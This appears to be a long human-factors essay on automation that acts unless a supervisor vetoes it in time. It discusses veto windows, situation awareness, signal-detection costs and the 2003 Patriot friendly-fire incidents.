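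They also noticed a drawback they called time-fragility. "Abort" may be good advice when it appears and dangerous a moment later. They argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and proposed a display that would show the time-fragility. According to Inagaki's later account, experiments by the three also showed that better displays alone were not enough, and that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between pilot and computer. Good wording can shorten T, but there was a limit to how much it could help in a second or two.

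### Level 6.5

Inagaki, Moray and Itoh added level 6.5 to the scale for cases with no useful veto window. At this level, the computer "executes automatically after telling the human what it is going to do" (Inagaki, 2017).

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), uses an example of level 6 to explain the gap that this level fills. When an Airbus A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. Unless they cancel the warning or take manual control, it then steers the aircraft to one side of its route, to avoid traffic below, and begins an emergency descent. The countdown works because the descent can wait ten seconds. Level 6 is unsuitable if acting even two or three seconds later would be too late. Inagaki would rather have a computer ready to act immediately unless people can be relied on to finish the necessary action within about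 a second.

The Japanese train protection system ATS-P is a typical example. If a train is going too fast and may run past a stop signal, the system sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake at the same moment. Similarly, some cars warn the driver while steering back into their lane, and stability control warns the driver while braking individual wheels to correct a skid. These notices serve a different purpose from those at level 6. They help the driver understand why the vehicle has suddenly moved or slowed, without having to work it out while driving.

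By this reasoning, a very short veto window can be worse than none. In the valve example, about 1% of vetoes would arrive within a two-second window. At level 6.5, those vetoes would be lost, but the valve would close two seconds sooner every time. The Aegis naval defence system similarly has a fully automatic mode because an operator may be unable to complete the required actions in time.

Automatic emergency braking in cars falls on or near this boundary. In systems built to UN Regulation 152, which sets international requirements for such braking in cars and vans, a collision warning normally comes before the braking. The warning gives an attentive driver a chance to brake or swerve, but hardly any time to work out that it is false and stop the car from braking. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres each second. Hard braking on a dry road can stop it in about 12 metres,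 so waiting one more second for the driver to object would take more road than the braking itself.

Inagaki describes a kind of braking system that brakes without warning the driver and displays a message once the car has stopped. This is level 7, although the driver will feel the braking before the message appears.

Automatic ground collision avoidance in combat aircraft handles the shortage of time differently. When the aircraft is heading for the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up aggressively, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft clear. Inagaki places this at level 6.

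The train system brakes as soon as it sounds the alarm, but the aircraft system waits until the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. The wait matters because combat pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would take control from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. A computer can begin a recovery almost instantly, so it can start later than a person could and still clear the ground, which leaves the pilot some time to act first.

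This veto is odd because the pilot prevents the computer from pulling up by pulling up first. That works well for a pilot who agrees about the danger and wants to stay in control, but it is less useful to one who correctly believes the warning is false and wants to avoid pulling up.

### What waiting costs

People catch few mistakes in a short veto window. A longer window, where the process allows one, delays correct actions as well as wrong ones, because the computer cannot distinguish between them.

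Suppose again that one valve closing in 20 is wrong, and that each wrong closing spoils a $10,000 batch. Lengthening the window from 10 to 20 seconds raises the highest possible timely veto rate from 65% to 94%, which saves at most about $2,900 for every 20 closings. It also delays the 19 correct closings by a total of 190 seconds, so the longer window is worthwhile only if the leaking solvent costs less than about $15 a second. Going from 20 to 30 seconds adds the same delay but saves only about $500 more, so it is worthwhile only if the leak costs less than about $2.60 a second.

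These sums are based on a leak that does the same damage every second, but many hazards get worse over time. If a fire doubled in size every ten seconds, it would be eight times as large at the end of a 30-second window as at the start. The most damage would then occur in the final seconds of the window, which also add the fewest vetoes.

A second button that carries out the action at once would reduce the delay. An operator who could see solvent on the floor could press it instead of waiting for the countdown to end. But the button would not help with a leak that happened while the operator was out of the room, and operators who had pressed it many times might begin to press it without checking first.

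The veto level is not necessarily slower overall. Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa simulated part of an emergency procedure at a pressurised water reactor, in which an operator or the computer has to shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about how reliable the people and the automation were. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time. It was probably faster than level 5 because the computer did not have to wait for permission. The reason it was also faster than level 7 is less obvious, but an operator who stops a faulty action early may save the time needed to correct it later.

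The simulation used assumed reliabilities and a software model of workload, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with real operators would be. Apart from completion time, it also found that the veto level involved more mental workload than level 7, which had the lowest of the three. An operator with no veto to exercise has less to keep track of.

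## Whether the supervisor stays aware of the process

The eight-second estimate for vetoing the valve closure applies to an operator who already knows roughly what the plant is doing. After five uneventful hours of watching the computer, an operator may have to work that out first. If this adds six seconds to every response, the chance that a veto takes effect within a ten-second window falls from 65% to 12%. With a 30-second window, it falls only from 99% to 97%. A longer window can therefore make up for some loss of awareness, if the operator uses the time to catch up.

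### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch an automated process instead of running it lose track of it, and they respond late or wrongly when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley divide it into four parts: people stop noticing changes on their displays, trust the computer too much, lose their grasp of what the system is doing, and forget how to control it by hand. The loss of manual skill hardly affects the veto itself, since anyone can press a button, but it matters afterwards, because an operator who keeps the valve open still has to deal with a pipe that may be leaking.

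A person's grasp of the system is usually called situation awareness. It involves perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At the solvent plant, the operator has to see that the two meters disagree, realise that one is probably faulty, and foresee that closing the valve would spoil a good batch. An operator could easily notice the disagreement but miss its probable cause and the effect of closing the valve.

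Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific in the 1980s. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot itself failed, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, if a plant computer kept speeding up a pump to make up for a slow leak, the operator would see nothing odd until the notice appeared.

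Slides from SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, distinguish between awareness of the automation and awareness of the system it controls. A notice mainly improves awareness of the automation. An operator who reads that a valve will close in 30 seconds learns what the computer is about to do, but very little about conditions in the pipe.

Notices also appear only when the computer has decided to act. If it fails to detect a leak, it issues no notice, and the supervisor has nothing to veto. A supervisor who waits for a notice before looking at the process may therefore miss the leak too. In a similar case, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit in 1987 because the crew had not set its wing flaps and slats correctly for take-off. They had relied on an automatic warning, which failed, instead of checking the settings themselves.

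### Whether a veto keeps people involved

A veto plausibly helps the operator stay aware of the process. At level 7, an operator who spots the faulty meter cannot prevent the valve from closing, and so has less reason to follow the meters closely than at level 6, where spotting the fault can save a batch. The notice also directs the operator's attention to the right part of the plant shortly before the action, while the operator can still veto it.

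The supervisor's job may itself make it hard to stay aware of the process. Kaber and Endsley describe a "passive information processor" as someone who observes what a computer or another operator does and accepts or rejects it, and they count this among the roles that take people out of the loop. A supervisor with a veto does almost exactly this job. Approving actions at level 5 is similar, but the person must at least press something before anything happens. At level 6, a supervisor with a reliable computer could go weeks without pressing a button.

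An experiment reported in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) gave some support to this pessimistic view. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, until the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had over the automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively taking them in.

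The step closest to level 6 in their five-step scale is "monitored AI", which has a veto but no stated time limit. The main finding concerns control across all the steps, so it does not show that a veto preserves much awareness. If passive processing is the cause, a veto should help only when it leads people to work out for themselves what is happening, and merely having a veto they rarely use would not do that.

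### Repairing a simulated spacecraft

The most direct evidence on the timed veto comes from *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002), in which people managed the system that controlled a simulated spacecraft's cabin atmosphere. An expert system helped them at one of three levels. At the lowest, it provided a guide for finding faults. At the middle level, which corresponds to level 4 of Sheridan's scale, it diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. At the highest, it also carried out the repairs, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

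*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the system, at its highest level, carried out repairs by itself unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. This condition is therefore a case of level 6 on Sheridan's scale.

In one trial in ten, the expert system failed completely and people had to find the fault without it. Fault identification slowed more at the middle level than at the veto level, although Lorenz and colleagues had expected the most automated group to suffer most. Records of what people looked at suggested that those at the veto level had more time to examine the fault while the system was working, because they did not have to carry out repairs. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that designers need not always choose a lower level of automation to protect awareness, as long as the displays make it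 easy to find information.

This result is encouraging for the veto level, but it does not show that the veto differs from full automation, because the study had no level 7 condition. The proposed explanation would apply just as well at level 7, where the computer also carries out the repairs and leaves people free to study the fault. Level 6 adds a reason to study the fault before the repair begins. Manzey and colleagues also point out that the fixed interval put people at the veto level under different time pressure from the others, and that everyone improved considerably with practice, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

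The interval may have helped because operators could use it to check the diagnosis without delaying the repair. Suppose the computer is ready to begin a repair and the operator needs 20 seconds to verify the diagnosis. At level 5, those 20 seconds delay the repair, so a busy operator has a reason to approve it without checking. At level 6 with a 30-second window, the repair begins after 30 seconds whether the operator checks or not. This is a guess about the spacecraft experiment, but it would be a real advantage of the veto level over the approval level. A second button that starts the action at once would remove much of that advantage, because checking would again delay the repair.

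### The same work with approval instead of a veto

Manzey and colleagues ran a related experiment whose most automated condition was the approval level. Fifty-six engineering students learned to supervise the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. The students then had to identify the cause and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

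One group of 14 worked without help. A second group received only a diagnosis, and a third received a diagnosis with a list of actions to carry out. In the fourth, the computer offered a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out the plan once the student confirmed it. The last two groups correspond to levels 4 and 5, and no group had a veto with a deadline.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three of the groups had their aid for the three blocks in between. The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block, when it misdiagnosed an extra fault.

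While the aid was right, students at the approval level ordered the correct repair fastest, in about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. They also spent less time verifying the aid's diagnosis than the group that received only a diagnosis. For simple faults, they still opened as many of the necessary readings as everyone else. But for the most complicated faults, they tended to skip the last part of the check, which required operating the controls and seeing how the system responded.

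The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 aided students. Six of them had received only a diagnosis, seven had received a diagnosis and a list of actions, and five were at the approval level. The groups were too small for these differences to mean much. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misidentified the same fault, so having an aid seems to have mattered much more than how much of the work it did. This is a reason not to expect too much from a change between neighbouring levels.

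Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They read them all at their usual pace, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down at the contradictory ones. If a plant recorded only which screens its operators opened during a countdown, those eleven would have appeared fully attentive in its records.

When the students returned to manual work in the fifth block, the results differed from those of the 2002 spacecraft experiment. Among students who had used the approval level, oxygen was out of range for slightly longer than in the first block, while the other aided groups had improved. Manzey and colleagues regard this as weak evidence. The other groups had also been controlling the oxygen by hand, so they may have improved because of practice rather than greater awareness. Like the students who used the approval level, a supervisor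 at level 6 would not get that practice.

Comparing the two experiments can't show whether the veto countdown helped people cope when the automation failed. People with a veto coped well and people with an approval button coped less well, but the participants, the aids and the kinds of failure also differed, even though both studies used versions of the same task. To isolate the veto's effect, an experiment would have to vary only what happens when the person does nothing, and keep the time for checking the same.

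### Knowing what is happening and taking over

A level of automation can improve a supervisor's awareness of a process while harming their ability to take it over, or the reverse. Kaber and Endsley's experiment with coloured boxes was partly a test of this. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer handed control back to the student for a minute at three random moments. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

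*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to report results from the same experiment. When the computer chose between the options, the students had higher situation awareness and a lower workload. Letting the computer carry out the chosen option helped them in normal operation but made them recover less well after the automation failed.

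"Supervisory control" was the closest of the experiment's ten levels to a timed veto. The computer generated the options, chose one and carried it out, and the person's only role was to share the monitoring with the computer. At the next level up, full automation, the computer did the monitoring alone. Neither level gave the person notice and a period in which to object.

Level 6 automates both choosing an action and carrying it out. If the results carry over, a supervisor at that level might answer questions about the process fairly well but be slow to take control of it. For a veto, knowing what is happening may matter more than taking control quickly, because the supervisor has to recognise a mistake and press one button. Running the process by hand becomes important after the veto.

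This also suggests caution about studies that measure awareness only by how quickly people recover from a failure. At the solvent plant, an operator might know that a meter is faulty and still fumble with the pump controls afterwards. The slow recovery would look like poor awareness, even though the operator could have vetoed the closing in time.

### Trust when the computer does not wait

A supervisor who has lost track of the process may also object to correct actions. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked participants to rate their trust in automation that can change its own level and take over decisions when time is short. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when it was correct but the participant disagreed with it.

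Itoh and colleagues looked separately at cases where the automation took a safety action without letting anyone intervene, which corresponds to level 6.5 or above, not to the veto level. Trust held up if the automation was perfectly reliable, but tended to fall after such an action if it was only highly reliable. They took this as a sign that people will accept such automation more readily if they are aware of the situation.

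At level 6, the same disagreement could lead to a false veto. An operator who has not monitored the pipe for an hour might see a notice that makes no sense to them, distrust the computer, and keep the valve open during a real leak. Trust ratings alone are not enough to determine how often this would happen.

### A simulated operator who never drifts

In the reactor simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001), level 6 was the fastest and level 7 had the lowest workload, but how far those results apply to awareness depends on the task simulated. As Inagaki describes it, the emergency was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water into steam. The emergency procedure has seven steps, each made up of several smaller steps. The simulation covered one of these smaller steps, in which somebody has to send a command to close a valve,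 operate the valve, and check that it has closed.

The researchers drew this work as a network of small tasks, some for the operator and some for the computer, with branches for decisions such as whether to permit or stop the automation. A program then simulated the network many times for each level, with outcomes determined by chance. It calculated workload from moment to moment, based on the theory that tasks interfere with one another when they use the same mental resources, as two tasks involving words do.

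The researchers chose the operator's reliability in advance. In a real control room, the level of automation might change how reliable people are, because someone who has only watched for hours may be slower and more often wrong. The simulation could not include such a decline unless the researchers entered it. With that decline, Level 6 might lose some or all of its time advantage.

The low workload found at level 7 is also not always an advantage. It helps in an emergency, when the operator has plenty of other things to do, but on a quiet shift it may make supervision worse. Kaber and Endsley blame poor supervision partly on how little people have to do while everything is normal. A designer who chose level 7 for its low workload might therefore make the operator more likely to lose track of the process.

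### Students and licensed operators

The individual experiments disagree so much that researchers have tried to combine their results. A meta-analysis published in 2014 covered 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every step towards more automation improved the result and −1 if every step made it worse. More automation tended to improve routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51), but it also tended to worsen performance after people had to take over from failed automation (−0.34) and to reduce situation awareness (−0.29).

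The harm was greatest in the six experiments comparing automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these experiments, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. The computer selects the action at both level 6 and level 7, so the meta-analysis is a warning about both, but it gives little guidance on whether moving from one to the other makes much difference.

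Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. When Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, the pattern largely disappeared. The table gives the rank correlations with the degree of automation, and a dash means no result.

| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
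|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own specialty, commercial simulator | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, laboratory simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, full-scope simulator | 1 | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators, full-scope simulator | 0 | 1 |

The nuclear operators worked at four levels of automation for their operating procedures, and their situation awareness rose as the computer did more. The effect was large, accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the analysis did not explain. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the out-of-the-loop problem. It fits better with the explanation from the spacecraft experiment, that people who don't have to carry out every step have more attention left for the process.

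The table has two limitations. First, it records a zero, meaning a tie, whenever the difference between two levels is not statistically significant, so a zero may mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Second, of the five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers had a result for the main task after the automation failed. That result was also zero, but a single tie is weak evidence against the student experiments on what is arguably the most important question for a supervisor with a veto.

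Kaber defended keeping the levels in a revised form because designers find them convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a convenient model is not much use if it predicts badly, and that finer levels would not help if the underlying concepts were wrong. They would rather build prototypes and test them with skilled operators in realistic simulators, though they accepted that the levels might give valid predictions for simple work.

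Results from students with a few hours of training are too weak a basis for telling a nuclear plant how much awareness its operators will lose at level 6. But the experts' results do not show that a veto keeps them aware either, because the table orders the conditions only by how much the computer did. A plant that plans to rely on a veto would learn more by testing its own operators late in a shift with a wrong action they do not expect.

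Another possibility is to vary the level of automation so that the supervisor regularly has more to do. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed research for the NRC on adaptive automation, which changes its level in response to conditions such as poor performance or a high workload. They found that it generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. More limited evidence suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. The solvent plant could use level 5 on quiet shifts, so that the operator had to consider every closing, and level 6 when the operator was busy. The operator would then always need to know which level was in force, because doing nothing keeps the valve open at level 5 but closes it at level 6.

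Extending an experiment by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) could test the veto more directly. In the experiment, 24 Army aviators each did four sessions of a computer task that combines several flying duties. The sessions varied in whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and in whether the aviators chose to hand work over to it or had no choice. The sessions without a choice were closer to level 7 than to level 6. Adding sessions in which the automation took over after ten seconds unless the aviator objected, and others in which it took over after the same ten seconds regardless, would separate the effect of the veto from the effect of the warning and the delay.

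## Telling a wrong action from a right one

An operator who follows the process closely and has time to reach the button still has to work out whether a particular closing is a mistake. This is a detection task, like looking for tumours in X-rays, and two rates describe how well someone does it. The timely veto rate, h, is the share of wrong actions that the operator stops within the veto window. The false veto rate, f, is the share of right actions that the operator stops. An operator can easily raise h by vetoing more often, but f usually rises too.

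### What a veto is worth

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong. Stopping a wrong action avoids a loss of C. The supervisor does this for a share ph of all actions, so it is worth phC per action on average. Stopping a right action forfeits a benefit of B. This happens for a share (1 − p)f of all actions, so it costs (1 − p)fB on average. Every action also costs D for the delay and the supervisor's attention, whether or not anyone objects. Compared with full automation, the veto level therefore gains

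phC − (1 − p)fB − D

per action. A late veto counts as a miss.

Suppose the solvent plant has bought better meters, so only one closing in 50 is now wrong (p = 0.02). Stopping a wrong closing saves a $10,000 batch (C = 100, in hundreds of dollars). Stopping a right one lets $500 of solvent escape before someone finds the leak (B = 5). Delay and supervision cost $50 per closing (D = 0.5).

An attentive operator who stops 80% of wrong closings and 5% of right ones produces a gain of 1.6 − 0.245 − 0.5, or about 0.86, which is $86 per closing. A reluctant operator who stops 20% of wrong closings and 2% of right ones produces a gain of 0.4 − 0.098 − 0.5, or about −0.20, so the plant would save $20 per closing by switching to full automation.

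| Per 1,000 closings | Attentive operator | Reluctant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closings stopped, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Right closings stopped, out of 980 | 49 | About 20 |
| Share of vetoes that were correct | 25% | 17% |
| Average gain per closing | $86 | −$20 |

Even the attentive operator is wrong in about three of every four vetoes. Right closings outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so an operator who vetoes a small share of the right ones makes more false vetoes than there are wrong closings to catch.

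The operator should not veto less because of this, since a spoiled batch costs 20 times as much as the escaped solvent. If the operator thinks a closing has a probability q of being wrong, a veto gains qC on average and loses (1 − q)B. It is worthwhile when q is greater than B/(B + C), which is about 5% here, so the operator should veto even some closings that are probably right.

The reluctant operator's vetoes are also worth making, but they bring in only about $30 per closing, which does not cover the $50 cost of delay and supervision. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, can help show whether telling this operator to object more often would help. It separates a person's willingness to object from their ability to tell right actions from wrong ones. In the theory's simplest form, the evidence for right and wrong actions follows two overlapping bell curves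 of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, d′, measures how well the person can tell the actions apart. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve.

By this measure, the attentive operator scores about 2.5 and the reluctant one about 1.2. If the reluctant operator became as willing to object as the costs justify, h would rise to about 45% and f to about 9%, but the plant would still lose about $4 per closing. Encouraging the operator to object would therefore recover most of the loss, but the veto would save money overall only if the operator also got better at recognising mistakes.

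### Vetoes that carry no information

If the operator never objects, h and f are both zero, so the gain is −D and the veto level is full automation with a delay.

If h and f are equal but above zero, the operator stops the same share of right and wrong closings, so a veto doesn't indicate whether the closing was correct. Someone who tossed a coin over every notice would stop half of the wrong closings but also half of the right ones, and the plant would lose $195 per closing. A high timely veto rate is therefore no evidence of good supervision until someone has also measured the false veto rate.

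Random vetoes can still produce a gain if wrong actions are so common or costly that pC exceeds (1 − p)B by more than the cost of supervision. But stopping every action would then be better still, so the plant should switch the automation off.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion depends on how likely each is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. They noted that the method could also compare different modes of automation.

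At the veto level, the person judges only the cases that the computer has already decided to act on, so the person's error rates on those cases are the ones that matter. An operator might diagnose 95% of all low flow readings correctly and still have an h close to zero, if the other 5% are the ones the computer also gets wrong. A general test of the operator's skill would not reveal this.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

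Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, which is the approval level. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which is the veto level if the operator has notice and enough time to object. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had argued for caution about automatic mode since 1992.

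The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew checked the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded signal. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

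Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the launch. The British summary does not mention the mode. It calls the battery "autonomous" only because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic. Both descriptions could be accurate if batteries used automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, but that is a guess.

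If Scharre is right, the crew that shot down the Tornado had a safer default than a veto would have given them. But because they actively approved the launch, they probably would not have vetoed it either. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

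After this shooting, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order in effect approved firing, and the battery launched an interceptor that hit the F/A-18. The officer either did not know the battery was in that mode or had forgotten.

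Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes there was no missile, so the interceptor's seeker found the aircraft instead. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile.

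*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had spent part of the war with the same battalion, relies on unnamed Army sources for the sequence of events. The sources recalled that the order came only seconds before the supposed missile's predicted impact. The crew could have opened a display of the target's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check it.

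An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. The missiles destroyed the F/A-18 less than ten seconds after its pilot reported seeing the launch, by his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board nevertheless concluded that the officer had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. If the father's figure is roughly right, the timing supports Hawley, because ten seconds is very little time to doubt a target, check it and send an abort command.

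Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, almost shot down a second F/A-18 that was flying with the first. The battery's screen had also begun to show the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and the crew had orders to launch. They were further away and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. This is a single comparison from anonymous sources, but it is close to a natural experiment on how a little more time and a reading of the target's speed can help a crew recognize a false target.

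The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down the first F/A-18 showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery's commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft, so all 15 refusals were correct. But a crew that distrusted everything on the screen would probably have ignored a real missile too, so the refusals may reflect a rise in both h and f.

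The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain it. In practice, the rule was close to vetoing every launch, with h and f both near one. It prevented any more mistaken launches, and luckily no more missiles came.

### How often Patriot was wrong

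During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very accurate computer would often have picked the wrong target. If it had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so 31% of its targets would have been wrong.

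*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate. They also exclude the false targets that crews recognised and left alone, and Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. So p was probably well above 18% for the targets on the screen, and the crews must have been catching many of the mistakes.

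Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), which apply signal detection theory to Patriot, suggest one reason crews did not hold their fire more often. Failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If failing to launch would lead to 1,000 deaths and shooting down a friendly aircraft would lead to 10, a crew should hold fire only when they are more than 99% sure that the target is friendly.

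That calculation uses a worst case for B, but B should be an average. Most of the missiles would not have killed a thousand people. If a successful interception saved ten lives on average, the threshold would fall to 50%. The crew that fired on the Tornado was defending its own battery, so the thousands of lives on the slide hardly apply to that case.

The formula treats each action separately, so it leaves out the chance that a supervisor who misses the first mistake may still prevent later ones. The conditions behind the Tornado shooting could easily have recurred. Scharre points out that people halted the system once they saw something was wrong, whereas a battery that nobody could stop might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft.

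### Evidence the computer has not already used

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied mainly on the IFF signal to check the target, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm that it was hostile. But the computer had already used the missing reply, along with the flight path, to classify the aircraft as a missile, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argued that the battery failed to identify the Tornado because it depended on a single source of identification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. It also had no data link to headquarters, so it could not receive identifications from other systems, such as airborne radar. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to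 recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Several observers can agree because they share a source of error. Two batteries and a command centre all reported a missile on 2 April. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting one, all three would do so together only once in a million times. But if the same interference or shared data misled them all, the second and third reports added almost no evidence. Similarly, a plant operator who checks a suspicious flow meter against another display of the same meter learns little about whether the reading is correct.

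A camera pointed at the floor under the pipe would be better. If it showed a dry floor in 90% of false leaks and 5% of real ones, an operator who vetoed whenever the floor was dry would have an h of 0.9 and an f of 0.05. The gain would be about $106 per closing.

Independent evidence can also come from what a person knows about the world. Scharre describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a computer report in 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov had no better sensor than the computer, but he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered a false alarm from the satellites.

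### Reasons and doubts in the notice

A symbol for "ballistic missile" shows the computer's conclusion without the evidence for it. The F/A-18 crew had to open another display to see the target's speed. A notice that included the speed and marked it as unusually slow for a missile would have saved them that step and drawn attention to the conflict between the speed and the classification.

Marking the contradiction matters because people can look at the evidence and still miss it, as most of the misled students did in Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment. In a much worse case in 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew,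 who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported it as military and descending.

A notice can also state how uncertain the computer is, which helps the operator decide where to look. Suppose the plant computer can pick out the most doubtful tenth of its closings, and that 15% of these are wrong and make up three-quarters of all wrong closings. The plant could offer a veto only on this tenth and close the valve at once in the other cases. If the operator stopped 80% of the wrong closings in this tenth and 5% of the right ones, h over all closings would fall to 60%, but f would fall to less than half a percent. If delay and supervision also cost a tenth as much, the gain would rise from $86 to about $113 per closing.

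Showing the computer's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower when the computer is wrong. Riggs's sources said the F/A-18 appeared on the screen as a highly credible missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, and that it was unlike any false track the crew had seen. A notice giving the computer's confidence would probably have made the crew more likely to fire.

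### Practising on the computer's mistakes

Before the war, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Hawley found that operator training never covered this. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the British inquiry noted that the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not focused on identifying false alarms. Hawley concluded that such training encourages automation bias, or relying on automation more than is warranted. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew have.

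Part of the difficulty was technical. Riggs watched a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain that the system could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. Crews therefore first saw false tracks in situations where the tracks might have been real.

The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, taught operators to question the system's classifications, and increased oversight of decisions to fire. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator control, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended running the systems manually. Hawley (2017) thought that training was still too short and that crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

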